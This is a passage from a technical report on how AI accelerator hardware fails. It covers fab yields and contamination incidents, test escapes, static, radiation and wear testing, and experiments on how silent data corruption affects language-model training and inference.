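| 0.2 | 20% | 31% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 51% | 85% |

Spares help most when a manufacturing process is new. At 0.5 defects per cm², a large chip without spares would hardly be worth making, but with them its yield is as high as that of the same chip made without spares on a mature process.

If the analysts are right about 18A, its defect density took nearly two years to fall from just under 0.4 to about 0.1. TSMC attributes faster improvement to larger production volumes and a wider variety of products, because both help engineers find and correct problems sooner. This is some evidence that manufacturing delays AI's progress, since engineers have to make and test many wafers to learn what is wrong with a process. Supply has still grown rapidly. SemiWiki reports that shipments of wafers for AI accelerators were expected to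 grow elevenfold between 2022 and 2026.

### When contamination destroys production

Yield formulas describe a factory under normal conditions, but a bad batch of chemicals can reach thousands of wafers before anyone notices, because some defects only show up in the final electrical tests, weeks or months after the step that caused them.

On January 19, 2019, TSMC discovered contamination at Fab 14B, a factory in Taiwan. A supplier had treated one component of a batch of photoresist incorrectly, which created a foreign polymer in the resist and damaged wafers on the 12nm and 16nm lines. TSMC noticed only when yields departed from normal (TSMC, 2019). It expected to lose about US$550 million in first-quarter revenue and to recover nearly all of it in the second quarter by replacing the scrapped wafers. It eventually recorded a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about US$110 million. TSMC did not say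 how many wafers it scrapped. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions unconfirmed press reports of 10,000 to 30,000.

The accident at Kioxia and Western Digital's factories in Yokkaichi and Kitakami, Japan, affected flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives. PetaPixel's *Contamination at WD Facility Destroys 6.5 Billion Gigabytes of Storage* (2022) reports that operations suffered from late January 2022 and that Kioxia suspected impurities in a material. In February Western Digital (2022) estimated that it would have at least 6.5 exabytes (6.5 billion gigabytes) less flash to sell, and in March it raised the estimate to about 7 exabytes. The factories had returned to normal operation in late February, but the company expected most of the shortfall over its two fiscal quarters from January to the start of July, while output recovered. Neither statement gives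 a number of wafers. Market analysts at TrendForce thought the accident might raise flash prices by 5 to 10 percent in the second quarter, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia/Western Digital 3D NAND fabs*.

A more recent case involves high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. In a May 2025 investor call transcribed by MarketBeat (2025), the chief executive of the materials company Entegris said that traces of metal in isopropyl alcohol, which factories use to clean and dry wafers, had reduced yields at customers in Korea. The chief executive gave no figure for the loss or the recovery time, and Entegris had an interest in reporting the problem because it sells purifiers for the alcohol. Yields can also fall for reasons other than contamination. *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* (Tom's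 Hardware) reports that an accident during maintenance and trouble with new equipment reduced yields at the Chinese manufacturer for more than a month in early 2025.

Counts of lost wafers are often unreliable because they tend to come from outsiders. After a nitrogen supply problem at a Micron factory in Taiwan in 2017, analysts estimated a loss of around 60,000 wafers a month, while Micron described a minor incident with no effect on its business, according to Evertiq's *Micron denies reports of major malfunction*. In 2024 Samsung denied a rumour that it had discarded 2,500 batches of 3nm wafers, or roughly 65,000 wafers a month according to TrendForce's *Samsung Refutes Rumors Regarding 3nm Wafer Defects as Groundless* (2024).

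In the TSMC and Kioxia cases, where the companies gave details, the accidents delayed supply by weeks or months. They don't show that AI systems became less reliable, because scrapped wafers are never used. Users face a greater danger from wafers that the factory should have scrapped but didn't. TSMC said it discarded more wafers than it first planned, to protect the quality of those it delivered. Some contamination can also leave circuits intact but disturb them later, as did the radioactive traces that engineers once found in memory chips.

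### Defective chips that pass the tests

Some test escapes are unavoidable because nobody can test everything a chip might do. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. Even that could still miss faults, since an answer can depend on the previous calculation, as it did in the slow adder.

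Factories rely instead on scan tests. Extra wiring links the chip's storage cells into long chains. The test machine shifts a pattern of ones and zeros into the cells, lets the logic run briefly, then shifts out the results and compares them with the right answers. Software chooses patterns that would expose a list of assumed faults, such as a wire stuck at 1. Real defects often behave differently. For example, a cracked wire may still conduct, but slowly. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one broad class of defects, more than 90 percent of detections happen by luck rather than because of the bits chosen to expose the assumed faults.

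Chips need testing under many conditions because an intermittent fault may appear at only one combination of voltage, temperature and clock speed. The slowest path through a circuit can also change with the voltage, so a test pattern aimed at the slowest path at one voltage may miss the slowest path at another. Running every pattern at three voltages, three temperatures and three speeds would take 27 times as long as running each pattern once, and manufacturers regard more than several minutes per chip as impractical. Among processors that Google knew to be corrupting data, the median chip gave a wrong output only about once in 1,200 hours of checking.

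The chip industry aims for no more than 100 to 500 escapes, meaning defective chips that pass manufacturing tests, per million chips over their lifetime. Mitra and colleagues estimate that Google has to replace about 5,000 per million because of manufacturing defects, and that about 1,000 per million can corrupt data silently. The rate of silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven types of computing platform, and newer generations were not clearly better than older ones. If these rates held for a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, about 80 would be defective over their lifetime, and about 16 of those could give wrong answers without warning.

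These are one buyer's estimates. Google doesn't fully diagnose most of the chips it replaces, so the total of 5,000 is uncertain, and the figure for silent corruption is probably too low because Google's tests also miss defects. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of the defective chips back to their makers for analysis, choosing those that seem most informative. The makers could not reproduce the problem in 36 percent of these. Another 29 percent failed tests they had passed when new, so they had deteriorated in use despite burn-in, a period of high voltage and temperature at the factory that is meant to make weak chips fail before sale. In 18 percent of cases the maker found a gap in its tests and closed it, and in 10 percent it knew of the gap but had no test that worked. The other 7 percent were damaged in transit.

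Better factory tests could reduce the number of test escapes. Mitra and colleagues see little evidence that scan tests cannot find these defects, given suitable patterns and conditions. One promising method may need 10 to 100 times as many patterns, which would take too long in a factory but would be feasible in a data centre, where machines can test themselves when idle. For now, manufacturers cannot accurately estimate how many defective chips they ship. Test escapes count as good chips in the factory's yield, and the error rate appears only once buyers start checking the chips in use.

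## Laboratory stress tests: static discharge, radiation, heat and wear

A chip that passes every factory test can still fail later, because static, radiation and heat can damage or disturb it. Engineers study these causes by exposing chips to them, usually at far higher levels than in normal use, to reproduce years of exposure in hours.

A stress test may destroy the part, which must then be replaced. It may flip a bit in a part that remains sound, and error correction or repeating the calculation can then correct the error. Or it may leave the part marginal, meaning it still works but has become slow or leaky. Marginal parts are the hardest to deal with because operators have to find them and take them out of service, even though they pass most checks.

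A stress test measures how much stress a device can withstand, but not how often the device will be exposed to it in use. Physicists have measured the natural rate of radiation, so engineers can use radiation test results to forecast failure rates. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often static from a technician's sleeve discharges into a circuit board.

### Static discharge

Walking across a floor can charge a person to thousands of volts, and if that person then touches a chip, the charge may flow through it to ground. Engineers imitate this with the human-body model, in which a 100-picofarad capacitor, representing the body, discharges into one of the chip's pins through a 1,500-ohm resistor, representing the body's resistance. At 1,000 volts, the current peaks at about 0.7 amps and dies away within a few hundred nanoseconds. The chip's withstand voltage is the highest test voltage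 after which it still works properly. According to slides from a talk hosted by the engineering association IEEE, people start to feel a discharge at 2,000 to 4,000 volts, so a worker can ruin a chip with a lower withstand voltage without noticing.

The charged-device model covers cases where the chip itself holds the charge, for example after sliding through a handling machine. The tester charges the chip and then grounds one pin. With no human body to limit the current, several amps can flow in less than a nanosecond. *Updated Trends in Charge Device Model (CDM)* (In Compliance Magazine) describes such events as by far the leading cause of static damage in modern electronics factories. According to Electronic Design's *Identifying EOS And ESD Failures In Semiconductor Devices*, human-body discharges tend to melt silicon, while charged-device discharges rupture the chip's thin insulators.

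Designers protect a pin with extra circuitry that diverts the surge, and they now aim for less protection than they used to. For more than 20 years the usual human-body target was 2,000 volts. The EOS/ESD Association's *Electrostatic Discharge (ESD) Technology Roadmap* (2025), from the industry body that writes static-control standards, puts the current target at 1,000 volts and notes that some high-performance devices withstand only 100 to 200. The charged-device target has fallen from 500 volts in the early 2000s to 250, and to 125 for some of the fastest pins.

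Circuitry that protects against static discharge adds capacitance, which the signal has to charge and discharge along with the wire. The newest links reach 224 gigabits per second, which leaves about 4.5 picoseconds per bit. Charging an extra 0.1 picofarads through 50 ohms takes about 5 picoseconds, so even that small addition would blur one bit into the next. *In Compliance Magazine* reports that nobody can currently design a link this fast that also withstands 250 volts.

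Large AI accelerators rely on packages that contain several dies, and the connections between those dies have even less protection against static discharge. There may be tens or hundreds of thousands of these connections, which leaves no room for larger protection circuits. Connections made with tiny copper bumps withstand about 30 volts or less, and direct copper-to-copper bonds withstand about 5 volts. However, the connections are exposed only during a few steps in a clean room, and the finished package must still meet the ordinary targets at its outer pins.

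Factories have compensated for chips that tolerate less static by controlling static better. In one test, a person wearing a grounded wrist strap walked on an ordinary floor while experimenters added resistance to the strap and measured the person's voltage. The voltage stayed below 100 volts when the total resistance was 40 million ohms or less, and the industry's standard now sets the limit at 35 million. The EOS/ESD Association cites data on nearly 21 billion devices, in which chips rated to withstand less discharge from a human body were not returned with static damage significantly more often than chips with higher ratings.

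These ratings apply to loose chips. A circuit board holds more charge than a chip, so it releases more energy when it discharges, and a cable that has rubbed against a floor can discharge into the socket when someone plugs it in. The EOS/ESD Association finds no correlation between chip ratings and how well a complete system survives static. A chip's withstand voltage is therefore a poor guide to its risk in a data centre, where technicians handle boards and cables.

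### The dispute over latent damage

Static might also weaken a part without stopping it. For example, a discharge could partly break down the insulator beneath a transistor's control electrode. The transistor would leak slightly but pass its tests, then fail months later when the leak had grown. *Latent failures due to electrostatic discharge in CMOS integrated circuits*, a 1986 report from Sandia National Laboratories, documents two chips that failed late because this insulator had ruptured. One was from a set that experimenters had deliberately shocked and then put through a life test. The other failed while running in a system intended for a satellite.

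The main evidence against latent damage comes from returned products. The Industry Council on ESD Target Levels (2010), in *A Case for Lowering Component Level HBM/MM ESD Specifications and Requirements*, cites several large studies, covering millions of products, that found no link between earlier static damage and later failures from electrical overstress (surges that last longer and carry far more energy). If latent damage were common, chips with low withstand voltages should also be returned more often, but the council found that they were not.

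The council's members were mostly chip makers and contract manufacturers, and its purpose was to argue for lower targets. Its evidence also depends on correct diagnosis, and the EOS/ESD Association now thinks that many failures once attributed to overstress may have come from charged boards or cables. Desco Industries sells static-control equipment, and its *Questions And Answers* describes the studies as contradictory and latent defects as almost impossible to detect in a finished product. The Sandia cases show that latent damage can happen. The return data make such damage unlikely to account for a large share of failures among chips from well-run factories, but they can't rule it out for any particular chip.

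### How a particle flips a bit

Most neutrons pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus and produces electrically charged fragments, which free electrons as they move through the crystal. Freeing one electron takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a fragment that loses a million electronvolts frees about 280,000 of them. A modern on-chip memory cell may need only a few thousand to change its state. Alpha particles, including those from radioactive impurities in a chip's packaging, free electrons directly.

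The cell consists of two inverters, gates that output the opposite of their input, connected in a loop so that each keeps the other's output steady. When freed charge collects on the side that stores a 1, the voltage there drops towards 0. If it stays low long enough for the other inverter to respond, that inverter switches too, and the cell then holds the opposite value. The cell is undamaged, and writing a new value restores it. In a logic gate, the same charge makes a brief false pulse, which matters only if a storage cell records it at the clock tick. Error-correcting codes can repair the flipped memory cell but not a wrong sum caused by the pulse.

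Radiation can also do lasting damage. In latch-up, a particle switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and the current can burn the chip unless something cuts the power. Over months or years, radiation also traps charge in a chip's insulators and knocks atoms out of place, which degrades its transistors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) therefore recommends separate layers of defence, such as error correction for memory, duplicate runs of critical calculations, and checkpoints.

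### From beam counts to error rates

At sea level, only about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour, too few to test one chip in a reasonable time. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes tests of GPUs running neural networks in neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, nearly a billion times the natural rate, so an hour in the beam corresponds to about 110,000 years at sea level.

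To turn a count into a forecast, the experimenters divide the number of errors by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is an area, called the cross-section: the chip behaves like a target of that size on which every hit causes an error. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives the expected error rate:

errors per hour = (errors in the beam ÷ particles per cm²) × natural particles per cm² per hour.

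Engineers usually quote the rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours. The formula assumes that a single particle causes each error, as it would in nature. The experimenters therefore kept errors below one per thousand runs of the program, so that two hits in the same run were rare. The precision of the rate depends on how many errors they count, and 100 random errors fix it only to within about 10 percent. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) reports wide error bars after more than fifteen hours of beam time, because the experiment used a single GPU.

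Systematic mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta, Lo and Callegari of NVIDIA measured special test chips, because a beam this strong makes other components fail when a whole computer sits in it (*Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, 2024). When they weakened the beam tenfold, they expected the measured error rate to fall tenfold, but it was much higher than that. They call for better ways to measure the effect of low-energy neutrons. Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues found that such neutrons can add significantly to errors in modern memory cells (*0.1–10 MeV Neutron Soft Error Rate in Accelerator and Atmospheric Environments*, 2021). The usual sea-level figure of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour leaves them out, so a forecast based on it may be too low.

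A beam can also damage the chip under test. *NVIDIA uses ChipIr to reduce errors in GPU systems* (2022), from ISIS, the British laboratory that runs one of these beams, reports that NVIDIA's researchers found unexpected intermittent errors in GPU memory because the beam had weakened some cells. The researchers had to separate these errors from the temporary bit flips before they could design a better error-correcting code, since counting both would have overstated the natural error rate.

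### AI accelerators in the beam

Google has studied whether its AI chips, called TPUs, could work in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant but radiation is much stronger than on the ground. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put Trillium TPUs in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons while the chips ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a language-model-style workload. The team measured exposure in rads, a unit of absorbed energy, and estimated that a shielded chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The table converts their results at that rate.

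| Effect | Dose | Equivalent in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result in the AI workload | one per 14 to 20 rads | 8 to 10 a year per chip |
| Memory error that the code cannot correct | one per 44 rads | 3 or 4 a year per chip |
| Crash caused by the host computer's processor | one per 450 rads | one in 3 years |
| System-level crash of a TPU | one per 5,000 rads | one in 33 years |
| First irregularities in stacked memory | after 2,000 rads | after 13 years |
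| No permanent failure from accumulated dose | up to 15,000 rads | 100 years |

Permanent damage from accumulated dose therefore looks like a minor problem for a five-year mission, though only one chip received the highest dose. Silent errors are more serious. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the rate probably acceptable for answering queries, since a chip that gave one answer a second would get about one in 3 million wrong. They leave the effect on training for further study, but a training run on 16,000 such chips in orbit would have a silent error about every four minutes.

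The same chips should have far fewer radiation errors on the ground. Google's figures give a cross-section of 6 to 9 billionths of a square centimetre per chip. If neutrons affect the chip about as much as these protons do, which is only roughly true, 16,000 chips at sea level would have one silent error from cosmic rays every three to five weeks. Defective chips are probably a bigger source of silent errors. A cluster of this size might contain about 16 of them, and if each made one error every 1,200 hours, together they would produce one about every three days.

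Results for other AI chips vary. Roffe and Stansberry tested a small accelerator for NASA with heavy ions, which free much more charge than protons do (*EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*). Space Daily, relaying the manufacturer's account, reports no destructive events. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* describes a heavy-ion test in which NVIDIA's small Jetson Orin computer corrected about 80 percent of upsets and suffered no destructive latch-up. But *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cites earlier work that judged two other small accelerators, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, fit only for short missions in low orbit. It adds that a beam test reveals little about how an error spreads inside a chip, because experimenters can observe few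 of the internal signals.

Google can now check its forecast using a satellite with four TPUs, which went into orbit on October 1, 2026, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) reports that the satellite had returned its first AI response by the end of the month. If the four chips are as sensitive as the ones tested in the beam, receive the predicted dose and run all the time, they should make about 35 silent errors a year in total.

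### Heat and wear

Chips also wear out from ordinary use, and heat speeds this up. One mechanism is electromigration, in which electrons flowing through a narrow wire push some of its metal atoms along. Where more atoms leave than arrive, a void opens, and where they pile up, the metal can bulge and touch a neighbouring wire. A void narrows the wire, which raises the current density there and speeds up the damage. In the standard formula, published by the engineer James Black in 1969, a wire's lifetime is inversely proportional to roughly the square of its current density, so doubling the density cuts the lifetime to about a quarter.

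A second mechanism weakens transistors by slowly raising their threshold, the voltage at which they switch on. While a transistor is on, the electric field across its thin insulator breaks chemical bonds and traps charge there, especially at high temperatures. As the threshold rises, the transistor passes less current. The shift is fastest at first. If it grows with the fifth root of time, which is typical, half of the ten-year shift occurs in the first four months. Part of the shift disappears when the transistor switches off, so a slow measurement will underestimate it.

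Both mechanisms delay signals, as in the slow adder, so they usually make a chip marginal before they destroy it. Operators can lower the clock speed or keep the chip cooler, but eventually they have to retire it.

### From test hours to years of use

Manufacturers can't wait ten years to find out whether a chip lasts ten years, so they run samples hot. Many wear processes require atoms to cross an energy barrier, and the share that have enough energy rises steeply with temperature. Comparing the rates at two temperatures gives the Arrhenius acceleration factor:

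AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Here Eₐ is the activation energy, or the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvins. Suppose chips are tested for 1,000 hours at 125°C (398 K), will operate at 70°C (343 K), and wear by a process with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. The exponent is 8,123 × (1/343.15 − 1/398.15), or 3.27, so the factor is about 26. The test is then equivalent to about 26,000 hours, or three years, of continuous use at 70°C.

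That figure is very sensitive to its inputs. With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, the same test would represent only 14 months, and with 0.9 eV, more than seven and a half years. If the chips ran at 85°C instead of 70°C, the three years would shrink to 13 months. Engineers can estimate the activation energy by testing at several temperatures, but they still have to assume that the same process dominates at the lower temperature of normal use. Some kinds of wear don't follow the formula. Solder joints, for example, crack from repeated heating and cooling, which a test at constant temperature will not reveal.

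Small samples also limit what these tests can show. A common test uses 231 chips and allows no failures. If one chip in a thousand were going to wear out within the simulated period, such a sample would still pass 79 percent of the time. After a pass, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1.3 percent of chips will fail in that period, which for 16,000 accelerators could mean up to about 200 chips.

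Accelerated tests are therefore good for comparing designs and for catching a process that would make most chips wear out early. They are much worse at predicting the few chips that will go bad first, and operators' records of the age at which GPUs began to miscalculate are better evidence for that. Engineers can shorten the tests by raising the temperature, but a hotter chip is more likely to fail in a way it never would in use. The 1,000-hour example takes six weeks and would take less than two at 150°C.

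## Controlled experiments: what corrupted arithmetic does to a model

A worn or defective chip that keeps running can put wrong numbers into the model it is training. The harm depends largely on which bit of a number is wrong. A number in the 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Its size is (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, and the fraction bits are all 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit gives 0.50390625, an error of less than 1 percent. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent from 126 to 254 and gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

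*TrainSDC* gives the general rule for flips in the exponent, whose bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). Flipping bit j multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most of the numbers in a model, so flipping it usually makes a value enormous. For numbers from 1 up to 2, the result is infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through a whole model within a training step.

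### How training absorbs errors

Engineers call it masking when an error has no effect on the final result. Rounding masks many small errors. In bfloat16, for example, an error of 0.004 in one term of a sum near 100 usually disappears.

Language models also normalize their data between layers, rescaling the list of numbers that represents each word to a typical size of 1. If one number in a list of 4,096 becomes enormous, normalization reduces it to 64 and the rest to almost 0. This keeps the error from overwhelming the next calculation, but the layer loses most of its information about that word.

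Gradient clipping limits how far one bad step can move the model. If the gradient's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit, usually 1, the software scales every entry down until the norm equals the limit. With a limit of 1, a corrupted entry of one million shrinks to about 1. The correct entries shrink by the same factor, so the model learns almost nothing from that step.

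The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also limits the damage. Most language models use a version of Adam, which moves each parameter by the learning rate times m/√v. Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. In a typical set-up, the newest gradient makes up 10 percent of m and 0.1 percent of v. A huge gradient G makes m about 0.1G and √v about 0.032G, so their ratio is about 3.2 however large G is. As m fades over the next few dozen steps, the parameter moves a total of about 32 times the learning rate in the wrong direction. It can then stay almost still for thousands of steps, because v fades much more slowly. Later training can repair the damage if errors are rare enough to allow time for recovery.

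### Flipping chosen bits

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tests what gets past these safeguards by flipping chosen bits while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On a single NVIDIA GPU, a tool that alters programs as they run flipped a bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction just before the instruction ran and restored it afterward, as if the arithmetic unit had misread the number once.

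In the first tests, the smallest model trained for 1,000 steps, with faults in about one step in ten. Bit flips in the sign and fraction had no measurable effect. Flips in some exponent bits made the model worse, and flips in the highest exponent bits produced NaNs. Errors in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, mostly faded. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did far more harm because they go directly into the parameter updates.

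Without clipping, a corrupted gradient could drive v to infinity, which makes m/√v zero and stops the model from learning. With clipping, training suffered repeated setbacks but continued. However, if the gradient's norm overflows to infinity, clipping scales the whole gradient to 0. In a cluster that averages gradients before clipping, one faulty chip could therefore waste the work that thousands of healthy chips did in that step.

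More frequent faults did more damage. Runs without faults ended with a loss of 4.30 (a lower loss means better predictions). Faults at one sensitive point raised the final loss to 7.38 when they occurred in every step, to 4.77 when they occurred in one step in 10, and to 4.33 in one step in 100. Faults in one step in 1,000 had no measurable effect. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among. A loss of 4.30 is a perplexity of 74, and 7.38 is about 1,600.

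Altenbernd and colleagues then tested software that looks for sudden jumps in the size of the parameter changes, or a gradient norm that is infinite or NaN, and repeats the suspect step. Without it, a burst of faults about every 100 steps over a 10,000-step run raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the middle one and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. On average, each burst set training back 30 to 40 steps. With the software, all three models matched their fault-free versions, and running time increased by about 1 percent. But the researchers switched the faults off during the repeated steps, and a chip with a lasting flaw might make the same mistake again.

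### Simulating permanent defects

To test more realistic faults, Tyagi and colleagues simulated the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 with single wires stuck at 0 or 1 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then trained two models of the older GPT-2 design, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, while replaying the patterns that the chip's own checks would miss. In each of 7,664 training runs, one of 16 GPUs had a simulated defect that corrupted 0.1 to 100 percent of its steps. The table shows the outcomes for the smaller model in three number formats.

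| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Defects that acted in 1 percent of steps or fewer made no measurable difference to perplexity in any format, but damage appeared at 5 percent and above. When a defect acted in every step, the median float16 run that finished still had a near-normal perplexity (28.58, compared with 28.54), but the worst 5 percent ended above 192. Early faults did more damage than late ones. Faults in the gradients of the model's weights did little harm, partly because the cluster averages those gradients over all its GPUs. Faults in forward outputs, or in the gradients that pass from layer to layer, had the highest crash rates, around 60 percent.

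In some runs, the loss stayed close to normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of the healthy run, and the finished models scored lower on two tests of language understanding.

Which format is safest depends on how one counts crashes. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 first and float16 last because perplexity varied least among the FP8 runs that finished. Ranking the formats by the share of runs left unharmed reverses the order. The researchers attribute the damaged float16 models to that format's wide range, but bfloat16's range is much wider. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one turns 0.5 into 32,768, while the same flip in bfloat16 gives about 10³⁸. The smaller error is more likely to leave a finite but damaged model, while the larger one tends to crash the run. An operator might prefer the crash, which is easy to notice and loses only the work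 since the last good checkpoint.

### Errors that fade and errors that last

A sudden jump in loss may do no lasting damage, so *TrainSDC* compares the largest rise in loss during a run with the rise that remains at the end. The experiments used two models, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In 1 percent of steps, the researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one part of the model by flipping four random bits in each.

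Within attention, the effect depended heavily on which numbers were corrupted. For each word, attention compares a list of numbers called a query with the keys of other words to set a weight for each, then adds up those words' values, multiplied by the weights. Corrupted values caused large jumps in loss that soon faded, while corrupted queries and keys caused only small jumps but did the most lasting damage. The weights always lie between 0 and 1, so even an enormous error in a query produces nothing that looks unusual in later calculations. But the error gives weight to the wrong words, and training then adjusts the parameters based on those weights.

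In the backward pass, the size of the gradients mattered more than which part of the model the fault hit. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has a stored exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times too large. If the software multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, every gradient grows by the same factor, and this one's stored exponent becomes 122, or 01111010. Bit 4 is now 1, so the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times too small, which does little harm. Dividing the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards restores their original scale.

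The defence in *TrainSDC* combines this scaling with two checks. The software computes all queries and keys twice, and it compares machines to find any whose signals grow unusually from layer to layer. In tests, it slowed training by 1.7 percent on a model with 1 billion parameters and by 6.8 percent on one with 0.6 billion. The researchers injected 813 faults over 814 steps, far more than any real cluster would tolerate. When each fault produced 100,000 wrong numbers, unprotected training collapsed, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the normal loss.

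With only 10 wrong numbers per fault, the checks caught 43 and 41 percent of the forward-pass faults, yet the final loss was again almost normal. Scaling alone accounted for most of that improvement. In the same tests, the recomputation method of Altenbernd and colleagues removed only about 40 percent of the lasting damage from these smaller faults and slowed training by 11 to 12 percent. As in the earlier study, repeated steps had no faults.

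### How realistic the injected faults are

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU with stuck wires, gate by gate, as it ran 63 small programs. About half of the 600 million wrong outputs were 0, often because a fault in the control circuits stopped a calculation before it wrote anything to memory. Only 1 percent were infinite or NaN, so software that checks only for those values would miss nearly all the errors. Of the remaining wrong outputs, fewer than 40 percent had a single wrong bit, and exponent bits were wrong least often.

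The single exponent flips that Altenbernd and colleagues studied are therefore among the rarer and more harmful errors. The random flips in *TrainSDC* hit exponent bits as often as any other bits, and Tyagi and colleagues gave extra weight to single-bit errors. Injection experiments probably overstate how often a fault produces an enormous value. Tung and colleagues left out slow circuits like the faulty adder, though they argue that errors from such circuits would spread along the same paths and look similar.

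### Training on defective machines

Researchers can use defective machines instead of choosing a fault themselves. Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy machine running the same training job. Their model followed the design of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, but had half as many layers in the first experiment. They measured the effects at three levels.

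The researchers first tested individual parts of the model. After each part, they copied the healthy machine's results to the faulty one so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this experiment. On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the numbers that attention produced in the forward pass were wrong. Another machine made about one error per 100 trillion numbers in a single type of calculation. Errors came in bursts, and some values were more than 100 times too large.

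Next, they let errors build up over one training step and compared the gradients. The largest difference was 5.1 percent of the true gradient's norm.

Finally, they let the machines train for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the parameters drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly. Most machines drifted at similar speeds despite very different error rates, so Ma and colleagues think that training amplifies any small difference. Different parameters do not necessarily make a model worse. When they fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model (trained it further on particular tasks), most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The answers from these models differed from the healthy model's no more than if a healthy machine had trained on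 the same data in another order.

The one severe failure occurred when the loss on one machine jumped near the end of fine-tuning. The resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91 percent for the healthy machine's model. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other tasks. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run, but their models recovered.

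Ma and colleagues also tried a checksum test on matrix multiplications, but it raised frequent alarms on only one machine. The errors may have been too small to distinguish from rounding, or may have occurred in other calculations. The test may also have reduced the errors by lowering the load on the chips. When the researchers checked one machine after every part of the model, it rarely made errors, but when they checked it less often, its gradients were wrong at every step.

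Researchers at Amazon later trained models on 12 defective machines to find out when faults do the most harm. With a low learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.17 percent above that of a healthy machine. A rate ten times higher gave a better model on healthy hardware, but several faulty machines did noticeably worse, and training broke down completely on one. The gap between faulty and healthy machines almost disappeared when the researchers kept the high rate but started from a healthy checkpoint saved after the early, less stable phase of training.

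The Amazon researchers also tried limiting each gradient entry separately, since ordinary clipping limits only the norm of the whole gradient. A fixed limit tight enough to prevent the breakdown made the model worse on healthy machines. A limit based on each parameter's recent gradients prevented the breakdown with less harm to the model, though the worst final loss was still 0.8 to 1.5 percent above the healthy result.

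Neither kind of limit prevented NaNs when the researchers trained a wider model, with more numbers per word, on one of the machines. The run still failed when they skipped the steps with NaNs. That machine had made no errors with the original model, perhaps because the smaller calculations never used its faulty circuits or put too little load on the chip.

Fault injection lets researchers repeat an experiment thousands of times and vary one thing at a time, so they can learn why a fault does harm. Defective machines have real faults, but these two studies used only 15 and 12 such machines. All of them had failed a provider's tests, so they cannot represent defects that those tests miss. Results from the two approaches nevertheless agree that most errors do little harm, that a few ruin a model, and that a normal loss curve does not prove that the hardware is healthy.

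### Errors while a model answers questions

After training, a wrong calculation no longer changes the parameters, but it can still change an answer. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit per answer while three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters took 13 tests. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on any test. A chip that answered one question a second and made one error an hour would make an error while computing 1 answer in 3,600. If a twentieth of those answers changed from right to wrong as a result, that would be about 1 answer in 72,000.

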